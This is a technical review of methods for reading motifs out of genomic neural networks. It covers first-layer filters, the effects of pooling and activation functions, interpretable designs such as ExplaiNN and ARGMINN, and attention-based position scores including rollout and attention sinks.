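*Chromatin accessibility prediction via a hybrid deep convolutional neural network*, which introduced the Deopen model, sets its threshold on these sums. It keeps windows above 70% of the highest sum the filter's weights could produce, whether or not any real sequence reaches it. Deopen's filters are 20 bases wide, and a given 20-base sequence is unlikely to occur by chance anywhere in the human genome, so this threshold can be much stricter than 70% of the observed maximum. Which windows pass also depends on how a constant is divided between the weights and β, although this division doesn't affect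 the activations. In the example, assuming AGATAA is the best possible window, the threshold is 9.8 and AGATTA fails. If all four weights at one position are raised by 4 and β is lowered to −8, the threshold becomes 12.6 and the sum for AGATTA becomes 13.5, so it passes.

At any threshold, the counts depend on how common each window is in the data as well as how strongly the filter responds to it. If the sequences had contained AGATTA eight times instead of once, column 5 at the 50% threshold would have eight Ts and four As. In the logo, AGATTA would then appear to activate the filter more strongly than AGATAA, although AGATAA activates it almost twice as strongly. Even if each window were weighted by its activation, T would still have 56% of the weight. Scanning random sequences with equal base frequencies removes this effect, but the motif then describes the filter's response to DNA that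 may never occur in a genome.

### Weighting windows by their contribution to the output

A window can activate a filter strongly and have little effect on the prediction. Lanchantin and colleagues compared two ways of picking one 9-base window from each of 500 sequences with a binding site. The first took the window with the strongest activation of any first-layer filter. The second used a saliency map, an output attribution based on the gradient of the prediction with respect to each base. For their convolutional network, the window picked by activation matched the protein's JASPAR motif in 173 sequences and the window picked by saliency in 244, averaged over 57 proteins. This is a harsh test of filters, because a filter that detects some other pattern can have the strongest activation, and a PWM built from many windows may do better than any single window. But it shows that the strongest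 activation in a sequence is often outside the binding site.

Bartoszewicz, Seidel and Renard (2021), in *Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data*, combined filters with output attribution. Their network predicts from a 250-base read whether a virus can infect humans. For each filter and each of 125,000 reads, they found the window through which the filter contributed most to the prediction, and weighted the window by that contribution when counting bases. If c is the contribution of a window, the weighted frequency is

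F[j, b] = Σ c · xₙ[i + j − 1, b] / Σ c

In the earlier example, if AGATTA contributed four times as much as each of the other four windows, T would make up half of column 5 instead of a fifth.

In practice the motifs barely changed. The position-by-position information content of the two kinds of logo had a rank correlation above 0.95 for every contributing filter except one, and the average difference was only 0.04 bits. The exception had a positive β and almost entirely negative weights, so its highest activations came from stretches of padding, where only β contributes. Bartoszewicz and colleagues suspect that the network used this filter to detect unknown bases. Ranking windows by activation had produced a meaningless motif for it and had not shown that the filter mattered to the prediction.

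They also divided each filter's contribution among the bases in the window. A base with weight w receives

w · c / (a − a₀)

where a is the filter's activation and a₀ is its activation on a reference input made entirely of Ns. If the activation is 10 above the reference and the filter contributes 2 to the output, each unit of weight is worth 0.2. A base with weight 3 receives 0.6, and one with weight −1 receives −0.2. Some bases appeared consistently in a filter's windows but had contributions of the opposite sign to the filter's own. This can happen when a base with a negative weight belongs to a common sequence whose other bases outweigh it. A plain logo shows such a base as part of the motif, while their coloured logos show that it works against the filter. All these scores depend on the reference input, and a different reference could change them.

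### Following deeper units back to the input

For a unit in a later layer, the window is the unit's whole receptive field. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *DeeReCT-APA* with a network that predicts how often a cell uses each of a gene's polyadenylation sites, the places where it can cut the RNA and add a tail of As. For the first layer, they kept the most activating 12-base window from each sequence and recovered AAUAAA and AUUAAA, the two most common signals for cutting. For the second layer, they ran each sequence through the network up to that point, found the largest activation and extracted its receptive field. One second-layer filter gave UUUAAA, a signal specific to mice, and another gave a run of Us. Because their dataset was small, they used training sequences as well as test sequences, so memorised sequences may have influenced the motifs.

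After max pooling, these wider windows no longer line up automatically, because the same pattern can start at different places in two receptive fields. If AGATAA sits one base further to the right in half the windows, and the flanking bases are random, most columns mix two different bases. The motif's information content falls from 12 bits to about 6.9, and its consensus is hard to recognise. A motif discovery program such as MEME can realign the windows, but it may find a pattern that is common in them but unrelated to the unit's activation.

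### Synthesising an input by gradient ascent

Activation maximisation constructs an input instead of searching for one in existing DNA. It starts with a table x of small random numbers, one for each base at each position. With the network's weights fixed, it repeatedly changes x in the direction that most increases

a(x) − λ · Σ x²

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit and the second term stops the entries from growing without limit. Each step adds a small multiple of ∂a/∂x − 2λx to x. The unit can be a filter deep in the network or one of the final predictions.

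A first-layer filter needs no search, because the best DNA sequence takes the base with the highest weight at each position. If the input doesn't have to be valid DNA, the optimum is x = W / (2λ), a scaled copy of the filter's weights. It contains negative amounts of every base with a negative weight, which no DNA sequence can have. Deeper units have no such simple formula, but optimising their input also gives something that isn't a DNA sequence. As Bartoszewicz and colleagues point out, the result is a dense table of numbers, whereas the network's real inputs are one-hot. A position might hold 0.9 of G, 0.6 of A and −0.2 of C. Rounding each position to its highest-valued base, here G, gives a valid sequence but may lower the activation, so the rounded sequence has to go back through the network.

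The method can still find patterns that are too long for any single filter. Onimaru, Nishimura and Kuraku (2020), in *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network*, trained a network on accessible DNA from mouse embryonic stem cells and two embryonic tissues. An input optimised specifically for the stem cells contained motifs of OCT4/SOX2 and KLF4, factors that help keep such cells able to form any tissue. An input optimised for all three samples contained many motifs for CTCF, a protein that helps organise chromatin in most cells. Some of these motifs had a second, smaller pattern beside them that resembled part of a known longer version of the CTCF site.

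The results depended on the starting values, and from some of them the optimisation never converged. Onimaru and colleagues caution that the inputs they published may not be the best ones. Lanchantin and colleagues also optimised an input for each of 57 proteins, but only 19 of those from their convolutional network matched the right JASPAR motif.

Even an optimised input that is valid DNA may be unlike anything in a genome. Onimaru and colleagues obtained irregularly repeated copies of the same few patterns, an arrangement that may never have occurred in the training data. Such an input shows which patterns raise the activation but gives little information about how often or in what arrangement they occur in real regulatory DNA. Greedy mutagenesis, which *DeepGeSeq* offers alongside gradient ascent, changes individual bases and keeps the changes that help. The input remains valid DNA throughout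 but can still drift far from natural sequences.

### WTKO-CNN, an example from 2026

*WTKO-CNN* (Dey, 2026) used first-layer filters to study how losing a gene changes chromatin accessibility. The network reads 600 bases around an accessible site and predicts whether the site is open only in normal mouse cells or only in cells without the gene. Dey trained it separately for three deleted genes: *RelA*, which encodes part of the transcription factor NF-κB; *LSD1*, which encodes an enzyme that modifies chromatin; and *Ebf1*, which encodes a transcription factor important in B cells. The network has 64 first-layer filters of width 10, then 128 more filters of the same width, an attention layer and a small output head.

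Dey trained the network five times from different random starting points, extracted the windows that most activated each first-layer filter, and kept sequences that recurred across runs. Dey then used MEME to build motifs from these sequences and Tomtom to compare the motifs with JASPAR's 2022 vertebrate collection. Repeating the training is a useful safeguard because a pattern that appears in only one run may be due to its random starting point. However, Dey gives no activation cutoff for the windows, so the sharpness of the motif logos is hard to interpret.

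The *Ebf1* result is the most convincing. The filters yielded motifs for the EBF family, which includes the deleted protein, and for the RUNX family. HOMER, a separate motif enrichment program, found the EBF1 motif in 21% of the normal-only test sites and 8% of the knockout-only sites. It found the RUNX1 motif in 15% of the normal-only sites and 44% of the knockout-only sites. A network could therefore use either motif to tell the two groups apart. But HOMER analyses only the DNA, so its agreement with the filters does not show that this network's predictions depend on these motifs.

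For *RelA*, the top filter motifs matched the AP-1 and SP families but not NF-κB. This may be correct, since losing one factor can change accessibility indirectly, and HOMER found an AP-1 motif in 60% of the knockout-only sites and 37% of the normal-only ones. But the motifs do not identify the protein whose loss caused the change.

The matches are weak evidence, because Dey accepted any with a p-value below 0.05. At that level, a random motif would match about 50 profiles in a collection of 1,000. The windows also came from both classes of site, so we cannot tell from a filter's motif whether the filter responds more strongly to one class, or which one.

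The network's accuracy was 68% for *RelA*, 84% for *LSD1* and 79% for *Ebf1*. These figures are probably too high, because Dey chose the version of each network that did best on the two chromosomes also used to report its accuracy. The *LSD1* test set was also small. Dey's saliency analysis took three short sequences from each test site, 243 in all, which implies 81 sites and a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

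Dey did not test whether inserting the motifs into other sequences or deleting them from the test sites changed the predictions. Thompson, Martín and colleagues (2025), in *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation*, ran an insertion test on a network that takes protein sequences, not DNA, as input. They built motifs from windows whose activation was at least 75% of a filter's maximum, placed each motif in a set of background sequences and measured the average change in predicted aggregation.

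## Why one filter often does not hold one motif

The filter-maximising method builds one motif per filter, which works best if each filter has learned one motif and no other filter has learned the same one. Ordinary training enforces neither condition, because it rewards accurate predictions and a network can predict just as accurately when several filters share a motif. This arrangement is called a distributed representation. Some filters may be near-copies, while others may hold fragments that a later layer joins. One filter may also respond to two unrelated motifs.

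### How a second layer joins fragments

Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, give a toy example in which two filters, one for CAC and one for GTG, can together distinguish three longer patterns. These are CACGTG, GTGCAC and CACNNNGTG, where N is any base. If the network then applies max pooling to groups of three positions, the GTG activation in CACGTG always lands in the group after the CAC activation, because GTG starts three bases after CAC. In CACNNNGTG it lands two groups later, and in GTGCAC it comes first. A second-layer filter that spans three groups can respond to only one of these arrangements. However, after pooling, CACNGTG still looks like CACGTG in two of its three possible alignments with the pooling groups, and like CACNNNGTG in the third.

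If pooling covers 20 positions instead, both activations usually fall in the same group. This happens in 17 of the 20 possible alignments for CACGTG and GTGCAC, and in 14 of 20 for CACNNNGTG. The second layer then receives the same two numbers for all three patterns and cannot tell them apart, so the network can predict accurately only if its first-layer filters learn whole patterns. With small pooling, they do not need to. Once the second layer can assemble the motifs, the training error is low, the gradients that update the weights shrink towards zero, and the first-layer filters continue to detect only fragments.

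### Two motifs in one filter

A first-layer filter adds up one weight per position, so a filter that responds to two motifs also responds to mixtures of them. Suppose a filter gives a score of 10, before the activation function, to both AGATAA and CACGTG, which differ at all six positions. Taking each base from one motif or the other gives 64 sequences, which form pairs with opposite choices at every position, such as CGATAA and AACGTG. Each pair uses the same twelve weights as the two motifs, so its scores also add up to 20, and at least one must be 10 or more. At least half of the 64 sequences therefore activate the filter at least as strongly as the motifs do.

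In real DNA, the two motifs may still make up most of the top windows. If half the windows are AGATAA and half are CACGTG, every column has two bases at a frequency of 0.5 and 1 bit of information. The PWM has 6 bits, while either motif alone has 12, and it gives the same log-odds score to all 64 sequences that take each base from either motif. Its logo resembles neither motif. If the split is 80 to 20, the consensus is AGATAA and the PWM has 7.7 bits, so the second motif looks like ordinary variation in the first.

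Clustering the windows before averaging them can separate the two motifs. NeuronMotif combines clustering with filter visualisation, and *Unveil cis-acting combinatorial mRNA motifs by interpreting deep neural network* describes its use on a network that takes messenger RNA sequences as input. Clustering matters even more in later layers, where a filter can respond to two motifs without responding to their mixtures, because the activation functions between layers make its response non-additive.

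### The pooling experiments

To test the effect of pooling, Koo and Eddy used 25,000 random 200-base sequences, each planted with one to five motifs from a set of 12 transcription factors. The network had to predict which factors' motifs were present. It had 30 first-layer filters of width 19 and 128 second-layer filters of width 5, with max pooling after each layer. They varied the first pooling size and adjusted the second so that the product of the two was always 100. They then built a PWM from each first-layer filter and used Tomtom to compare it with the motifs in JASPAR, accepting matches with E-values up to 0.1. They also ran the experiment on real 1,000-base sequences bound by at least one of the same 12 factors.

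In the table, AUROC is the probability that the network scores a random positive above a random negative. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, penalises false positives more heavily when positives are rare. The other columns give the percentage of first-layer filters that match a motif.

| First pooling size | Synthetic: AUROC | Matches a planted motif | Matches anything in JASPAR | Real DNA: AUPR | Matches one of the 12 factors | Matches anything in JASPAR |
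|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.972 | 0.7% | 24% | 0.626 | 2% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% | 24% | 0.609 | 11% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 13% | 45% | 0.601 | 51% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97% | 99% | 0.583 | 75% | 92% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98% | 99% | 0.580 | 75% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88% | 89% | 0.554 | 74% | 87% |

On the synthetic data, the network with no pooling and the network with a pooling size of 25 were equally accurate. Almost none of the filters matched a planted motif in the network without pooling, while almost all did in the network with it. Readers therefore can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its filters are readable.

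Several variations support the explanation that fragments survive only if a later layer can assemble them:

- Pooling over 50 positions but moving only two at a time keeps the layer's output long while still blurring positions. In that network, 89% of filters matched a planted motif.
- Second-layer filters only one position wide cannot combine neighbouring groups. With these, 75% of first-layer filters matched a planted motif even at a pooling size of 2.
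- First-layer filters three bases wide are too short to hold any of the motifs. The network still reached an AUROC of 0.968 with a pooling size of 2, but only 0.648 with a pooling size of 50.

The later layers held the whole motifs. In the network without early pooling, 85% of second-layer filters matched a planted motif. When Koo and Eddy added a third convolutional layer before the first pooling step, 89% of third-layer filters matched, compared with none in the first layer and 0.6% in the second. Someone looking for motifs in an existing network should therefore try the last convolutional layer before heavy pooling, provided little or no earlier pooling has blurred the windows. In the network without early pooling, the second layer's receptive field is only 23 bases, so its windows are still easy to align.

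The number of filters devoted to a motif is a poor measure of its importance. All 12 factors were equally common in the synthetic data, but some had more filters than others, which Koo and Eddy attribute to how easily training finds each motif from random starting weights. Increasing the number of filters from 30 to 120 reduced the match rate from 98% to 89%. They suggest that the first filters to learn the motifs reduce the error so much that the rest have little left to learn from.

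On real DNA, the least readable network was the most accurate. Koo and Eddy suggest that motif fragments can combine into a larger repertoire of patterns, whereas a network of whole-motif filters can detect only about as many patterns as it has filters. Adding filters can make up for this. With 120 filters and a pooling size of 25, AUPR rose from 0.580 to 0.637, slightly above the unpooled network with 30 filters. The published match rates for these larger networks on real DNA, including the error bars, are identical to those on synthetic data. This is probably a copying mistake, so we can't use them to tell whether the extra filters stay readable.

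### Exponential activations and attention layers

Large pooling discards positional information that deeper networks need. *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics* (Ghotra, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares it with an alternative from Koo and Ploenzke, who replaced the first layer's usual activation function, ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, with the exponential function. Windows that score 4 and 2 then have activations of about 55 and 7, so the ratio between them is about 7 instead of 2. With ReLU, a filter can respond to weak matches because later layers can cancel them. Exponential activations make this noise too large to cancel easily, so the filter itself has to separate the motif from the background.

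On the synthetic task, with exponential activations, an average of 94% of filters matched planted motifs in a network with a pooling size of 2, and 95% in one with four convolutional layers, over ten training runs. With ReLU, filters in these networks rarely matched. On real DNA, 58% of the deeper network's filters matched one of the 12 factors, up from 1%. When a Basset network was retrained with exponential activations, 62% of its filters matched a motif in JASPAR, up from 37%, while its AUPR barely changed (from 0.486 to 0.489). Steepness alone does not explain the improvement, because a version of ReLU with a slope of 400 did no better than the ordinary one. Reshaping ReLU and two other common functions to resemble the exponential for scores between −4 and 4 did improve motif matching.

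Ghotra and colleagues tested whether these remedies still work when attention layers follow the convolutions. Each network began with one of three first stages: one convolution with a pooling size of 24, two convolutions with pooling sizes of 4 and 6, or one convolution with a pooling size of 4 followed by an LSTM, a layer that processes the sequence step by step. Some networks had no further layers of these kinds, while others added different combinations of LSTM, attention and up to four transformer layers. They trained each network on Koo and Eddy's synthetic task, once with ReLU and once with exponential activations in the first layer.

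The first stage mattered much more than the stages after it. With small pooling, exponential activations greatly increased the share of filters that matched a planted motif, compared with ReLU. With a pooling size of 24, filters learned motifs well with either function, and ReLU was slightly ahead. The share of filters that matched only an irrelevant JASPAR motif stayed below about 15% and hardly depended on the activation function. These results describe only successful training runs, because Ghotra and colleagues trained each model ten times and kept the three most accurate versions.

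They also conclude that when the filters hold only fragments, the attention layers help assemble them into motifs. Strong attention between two nearby positions in such a network may therefore link two halves of one site rather than the sites of two proteins.

The experiments date from 2019 to 2021. A 2026 review by Nagai and colleagues also concludes that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs unless the architecture encourages this, for example through large pooling or highly nonlinear activations. Koo is an author of the review and of all the experiments, so the review is not an independent check. The review reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that re-expresses hidden states as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features also often hold a fragment of a signal or several signals merged together.

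### ExplaiNN: filters that cannot combine

Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023), in *ExplaiNN*, designed a network in which no later layer can join fragments from different filters. It consists of separate units, each with one filter of width 19, an exponential activation, pooling over 7 positions and two small layers that reduce the result to a single number s. The prediction for task t is a weighted sum over the units u:

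yₜ = βₜ + Σᵤ wₜᵤ · sᵤ(x)

The product wₜᵤ · sᵤ(x) is the unit's contribution to that prediction for sequence x. In an ordinary network, estimating a filter's influence requires switching it off and running the sequences again.

A unit's contribution matters as well as its weight. Several units with CTCF-like filters had negative weights for predicting CTCF binding, which would suggest that the motif discourages binding, but their contributions were negligible. In another test, Novakovsky and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 163 factors and ranked each model's 100 units by contribution. For 139 factors, the PWM that best predicted binding came from one of the top ten units.

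ExplaiNN predicted the binding of 50 factors more accurately than ordinary convolutional networks with one or three layers, and nearly as accurately as DanQ, a more complex network that adds an LSTM. However, it did not recover clearly more motifs than DanQ. JASPAR groups the motifs of the 50 factors into 33 kinds. ExplaiNN's filters recovered 19 of these with 100 units and 21 with 300, while DanQ's ordinary filters recovered 19. DanQ pools over 13 positions, which is within the range where Koo and Eddy found whole motifs. The three-layer network pools over 3 positions and recovered fewer motifs.

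With this design, ExplaiNN cannot learn how two different motifs interact. On fruit fly enhancers, its predictions had correlations of 0.61 and 0.71 with measured activity in two tests, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for DeepSTARR, an ordinary convolutional network. ExplaiNN did learn that two copies of the same motif can reinforce each other, because both copies pass through the same unit. The loss in accuracy was small for chromatin accessibility in 81 types of immune cell, where ExplaiNN's average correlation was within 1–2% of that of AI-TAC, a network built for that dataset.

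When Novakovsky and colleagues fixed the filters to JASPAR profiles and trained only the rest of the network, it performed much worse on the immune cells. Letting training adjust the filters nearly restored accuracy, but more than 35% of the filters changed so much that they no longer matched their original profiles. One filter that started as the TFAP2C motif ended up resembling the EBF1 motif, so names given to filters before training need to be checked afterward.

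ExplaiNN has since become a tool for motif discovery. *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities* describes training it on little-studied human transcription factors to predict the height of each binding peak, so no unbound sequences are needed.

### ARGMINN: a penalty on overlapping filters

Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, prove that ExplaiNN cannot represent some simple rules. Suppose every sequence contains two of the motifs A, B, C and D, and a protein binds only if the pair is AB or CD. Suppose also that the prediction is a constant plus a fixed amount for each motif present. The predictions for AB and CD must both exceed the binding threshold, so their sum must exceed twice the threshold. The predictions for AC and BD must both fall below it, so their sum must be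 less than twice the threshold. But the two sums are equal, because each consists of all four motif amounts plus twice the constant, so no choice of amounts works. The proof assumes that each unit detects one motif and gives it the same score whatever else is in the sequence. Such rules occur in nature. For example, the protein REST binds two half-sites that must be in the right order and orientation.

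Their own network, ARGMINN, lets motifs interact but discourages filters from sharing them. At each position, the training procedure finds the filter with the highest activation, a. For every other filter b that is active on an overlapping window, it adds a penalty:

(activation of b) × (total size of a's weights on the shared bases) × (total size of b's weights on the shared bases)

Suppose two windows share six bases, the absolute weights of filters a and b on those bases sum to 5 and 3, and b has an activation of 2. The penalty is then 30. It would be zero if b had no weight on the shared bases. Two filters can therefore learn different parts of a long motif without a penalty, but they are penalized if both learn the same part. A second penalty keeps all the weights small. All the attention layers that follow take their keys and values from the filter activations and their positions, not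 from the output of an earlier attention layer. This avoids some of the mixing that makes deep hidden states hard to interpret.

Tseng and colleagues compared ARGMINN with an ordinary convolutional network and with ExplaiNN, giving all three the same number and width of filters. They used six simulated datasets with 11 planted motifs in total, and five experimental datasets on protein binding and chromatin accessibility. These are the totals and averages across the datasets:

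| | ARGMINN | Ordinary network | ExplaiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: planted motifs found, of 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Simulated: filters matching no planted motif | 0 | 22 | 13 |
| Simulated: mean accuracy | 91.2% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Real: relevant motifs missed, of 18 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Real: filters matching no relevant motif | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Real: mean accuracy | 74.8% | 75.3% | 75.9% |

On simulated data, ARGMINN found each motif exactly once, and usually more precisely than the ordinary network did. Its best match to the motif of the factor SPI1 had a q-value of about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network. On real data its advantage was smaller, and its predictions were slightly less accurate. Tseng and colleagues expected this, because real datasets contain other useful signals, such as GC content, that a network restricted to motifs is less able to use. They also compiled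 the list of relevant motifs from what the tested methods had found, so a motif that every method missed was not counted as a miss. Their networks had only 8 to 20 filters, so the results do not show whether the penalty works in a model as large as Enformer.

When Tseng and colleagues added only the penalty to the ordinary network, its filters also learned clean motifs with little duplication.

Fragmentary filters can also make a network easier to fool, because fragments that are not the motif can affect its predictions. Tseng and colleagues took an ordinary network that recognised SPI1 sites with 88% accuracy and gave it sequences that had no site but contained short strings that strongly activate its filters. Its accuracy fell to 55%. On sequences that had a site alongside strings that suppress the filters, it fell to 48%.

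### Filters without a match

A filter that matches nothing in JASPAR is not necessarily a new motif. Tseng and colleagues simulated sequences that contained only planted motifs and random bases, and 22 of the ordinary network's 48 filters matched none of the planted motifs. Those 22 filters could only have held fragments or mixtures of the planted motifs, or patterns in random DNA.

An unmatched pattern is a better candidate for a new motif if it reappears after retraining the network from different starting weights, and if its top windows cluster into a single group. It also helps to check the next layer for a known motif that contains the pattern. None of these checks shows that a protein binds the pattern.

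### Matches to the wrong protein

A filter's match to a known motif can also be wrong. In Koo and Eddy's synthetic data, 24% of the unpooled network's filters matched a JASPAR motif, but only about 3% of those matches were to a motif that was in the data. At an E-value cutoff of 0.1, chance should produce matches for at most about 3 of 30 filters, but about 7 matched. The excess probably arose because a fragment of one real motif often resembles part of another. On real DNA, some matches to other factors may be correct, since the sequences also contain sites for proteins outside the chosen 12.

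Even when a filter has learned a whole motif, a database search may match it to the wrong member of a protein family. The AP-1 matches that Dey obtained for *RelA* included FOS, JUN and BATF, and the SP matches included SP1, SP2 and SP4. Small differences in p-value between near-identical profiles are weak evidence of which protein is involved, so it is safer to report the family and list every member that passes the cutoff than to name only the match with the lowest p-value.

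Sometimes the right protein is not in the database. *DeepVRegulome* (2025) describes a genomic language model fine-tuned to predict the binding of individual proteins. Of the 358 sequence-specific transcription factors it covered, only 190 had an entry in JASPAR under the same gene name. For the other 168, the best possible match was to a different protein. The study therefore sorts its motifs into identical matches, matches to a related protein, and novel patterns.

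Telling apart transcription factors in the same family requires information beyond the motif. Novakovsky and colleagues trained 350 DanQ networks, each on binding data for a single mouse factor, and used them in place of ExplaiNN's units to predict accessibility in immune cells. The unit for Pax5, which helps establish B cell identity, was important for predicting accessibility in B cells, while the units for Pax3 and Pax7, which regulate muscle development, contributed almost nothing. The units for Irf4 and Irf8 were important in different immune lineages. The combined model's predictions had a correlation of 0.335 with measured accessibility, compared with 0.360 for AI-TAC. The method works only for factors with binding data, and it identifies the factor whose binding pattern best predicts accessibility, which may not be the factor that opens the chromatin.

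## Scoring positions by the attention they receive

In a network with attention layers, researchers can also look for motifs in the attention weights. The weight αᵢⱼ is the share of query position i's attention that goes to position j. The accumulated-attention method scores each position by adding up the weights it receives. The reasoning is that a position probably matters if many other positions attend strongly to it, or if the position that feeds the output head does.

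### From attention weights to one score per position

DNABERT and DNABERT-2 place a classification token, CLS, in front of the DNA, and classifiers built on them usually predict from that token's final hidden state. The simplest score for token j is therefore the attention it receives from CLS, averaged over the H heads of a layer:

sⱼ = (1 / H) · Σₕ α⁽ʰ⁾[CLS, j]

This score is easiest to justify in the last layer. In earlier layers, information about a motif may first pass into another token's hidden state and reach CLS from there in a later layer.

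Enformer has no classification token, so its users need a score that covers all queries. In a matrix with one row per query and one column per position attended to, that score is the column sum

cⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

which researchers then add up or average over heads and layers. Here is a head with three tokens:

| Query | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
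| Token 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Column sum | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

If token 1 is CLS, token 2 scores higher than token 3 in the CLS row, 0.3 to 0.1. Token 3 has the higher column sum, mostly because it attends to itself. Without the diagonal, the column sums would be 0.35 for token 2 and 0.2 for token 3.

Both scores treat position j in a deep layer as if it still stood for input token j. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to correct for the mixing of tokens in earlier layers. A layer adds the output of attention to the old hidden state, so they average each layer's head-averaged matrix W with the identity matrix I, then multiply through the layers:

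A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Rᵢⱼ is the product of the weights along each path from input token j to final position i, summed over all such paths. The scores are either the CLS row of R or its column sums.

If every layer had the matrix in the table, the rollout column sums would be 1.60, 0.70 and 0.71 after two layers, and 1.70, 0.67 and 0.63 after three. Tokens 2 and 3 would swap ranks only because the network was deeper.

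Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on English text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word token, and measured the change in the prediction. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention from CLS was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. For rollout through all six layers, it was 0.71. On a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, rollout was barely better than raw attention, with a last-layer correlation with the gradients of the prediction of 0.13 compared with 0.09.

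Rollout is a rough approximation. It gives W and I equal weight, which assumes that attention and the old hidden state contribute equally, but the real ratio varies with the layer and the token. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers, normalisation and value vectors.

In deep networks, the rows of R can also become nearly identical. With 12 copies of the example matrix, every row would be within about 0.01 of (0.61, 0.24, 0.15), so the scores would hardly depend on which position makes the prediction. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) observed that this convergence strengthens with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. They point out that convergence alone does not show that a network has learned anything relevant to its task. So an untrained copy of the network is also a useful control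 for rollout.

### Some positions always score high

The column sums of an attention matrix always add up to the number of positions, n:

Σⱼ cⱼ = Σⱼ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = Σᵢ 1 = n

The second step changes the order of addition, and the third holds because softmax makes each row add up to 1. The mean column sum is therefore 1 for any input. Unless all the column sums are equal, at least one position scores above 1, even if the sequence contains no motif.

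Averaging over heads or layers preserves this total, and so does rollout. Let u be a column of n ones. Each row of a matrix A adds up to 1 exactly when Au = u. If Bu = u as well, then ABu = Au = u, so each row of AB also adds up to 1.

A rule that keeps the top 5% of Enformer's 1,536 bins returns 77 bins for a promoter and 77 for random DNA, and a motif finder may then report a pattern in either set. Comparing the mean attention of bound sequences with that of controls is pointless, because the two means are equal by construction. A better test is to run the controls through the whole procedure and count the motifs it reports, or to insert a motif and compare the score at that position with and without it.

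Because the total is fixed, a position's score also depends on how much attention other positions receive. Suppose a motif receives half of every query's attention in a sequence of 100 tokens, for a column sum of 50. If a second copy replaces one background token, each copy receives about a third, and the first copy's score falls to about 33. Someone comparing the two sequences could conclude that the motif matters less in the second, even though the network may use both copies fully.

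Some genomic language models predict the next base and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the column sums of their attention matrices favour the start of the sequence. If each token attended equally to all the tokens it can attend to, the first of 100 tokens would have a column sum of about 5.2 and the last would have 0.01. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for the number of queries that can attend to each token before applying rollout to such models. Scores from CLS sum to 1, so their mean is 1/n for a sequence of n tokens, and they need multiplying by n before sequences with different numbers of tokens are compared.

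### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws much attention while carrying little information about the input. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks, mostly in language and vision models. A common explanation is that softmax makes each query distribute a total weight of 1, even if no other position has anything relevant to it. The surplus can go to a sink, and if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the layer adds almost nothing to the query's hidden state. In BERT, the language model whose design DNABERT follows, the sinks are often CLS and the end-of-input token, SEP.

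Suppose that token 1 in the example is a sink. The obvious remedy is to delete its column and rescale each row to add up to 1:

| Query | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Token 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Token 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Column sum | 1.52 | 1.48 |

Token 2 now ranks above token 3, reversing their earlier order. Query 3 originally gave tokens 2 and 3 a combined 0.5 of its attention, while query 2 gave them only 0.3. Rescaling gives all the queries equal influence, which reduces the advantage token 3 had from attending to itself. If token 1 does not represent DNA, its row should arguably be deleted too. The column sums for tokens 2 and 3 are then 0.77 and 1.23, which puts token 3 ahead again.

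The original weights are the ones the layer used. The rescaled weights are the ones it would have used if the sink were masked and all the hidden states stayed the same. Neither set is correct in general, so it is best to report both and to distrust any ranking that differs between them.

Sinks can also be hard to identify. Su and colleagues describe one criterion that flags tokens whose column sum is more than 1,000 times the mean. The mean is 1 and no column sum can exceed the number of tokens, so the criterion cannot flag any token in a sequence of 1,000 tokens or fewer. In Enformer, a bin would need to receive 65% of all attention to be flagged. Identifying sinks in genomic models requires a lower threshold and evidence that the token is uninformative, because a real motif can also attract a lot of attention.

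Removing the special tokens may not eliminate every attention sink. In vision transformers, sinks often fall on patches of plain background, so a DNA model could plausibly use background sequence the same way. One check is to average the scores by position over many unrelated sequences. A position that scores high regardless of its bases is probably a sink or an edge effect. Another check is to replace the bases at a high-scoring position and see whether the attention remains.

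### Heads, values and outputs

Averaging over heads can hide a single head that attends to a motif. If one of the eight heads in an Enformer block gives a bin a column sum of 9 and the other seven give it 0.5 each, the bin's average is 1.56, which is lower than that of a bin with 1.8 in every head. This concern is realistic because *Explainability in transformer models for functional genomics* reports that individual heads of a transformer trained to detect transcription start sites, where cells begin copying genes into RNA, had specialised in particular transcription factor binding sites.

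Reading the heads one at a time has the opposite problem of producing too many matrices. DNABERT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 for each sequence. *The DNA dialect*, a guide to genomic language models, warns that a single head gives an incomplete picture. *Decoding promoter activity from DNA sequence using pre-trained language models* could not easily link DNABERT-2's attention maps to regulatory elements and used output attribution instead.

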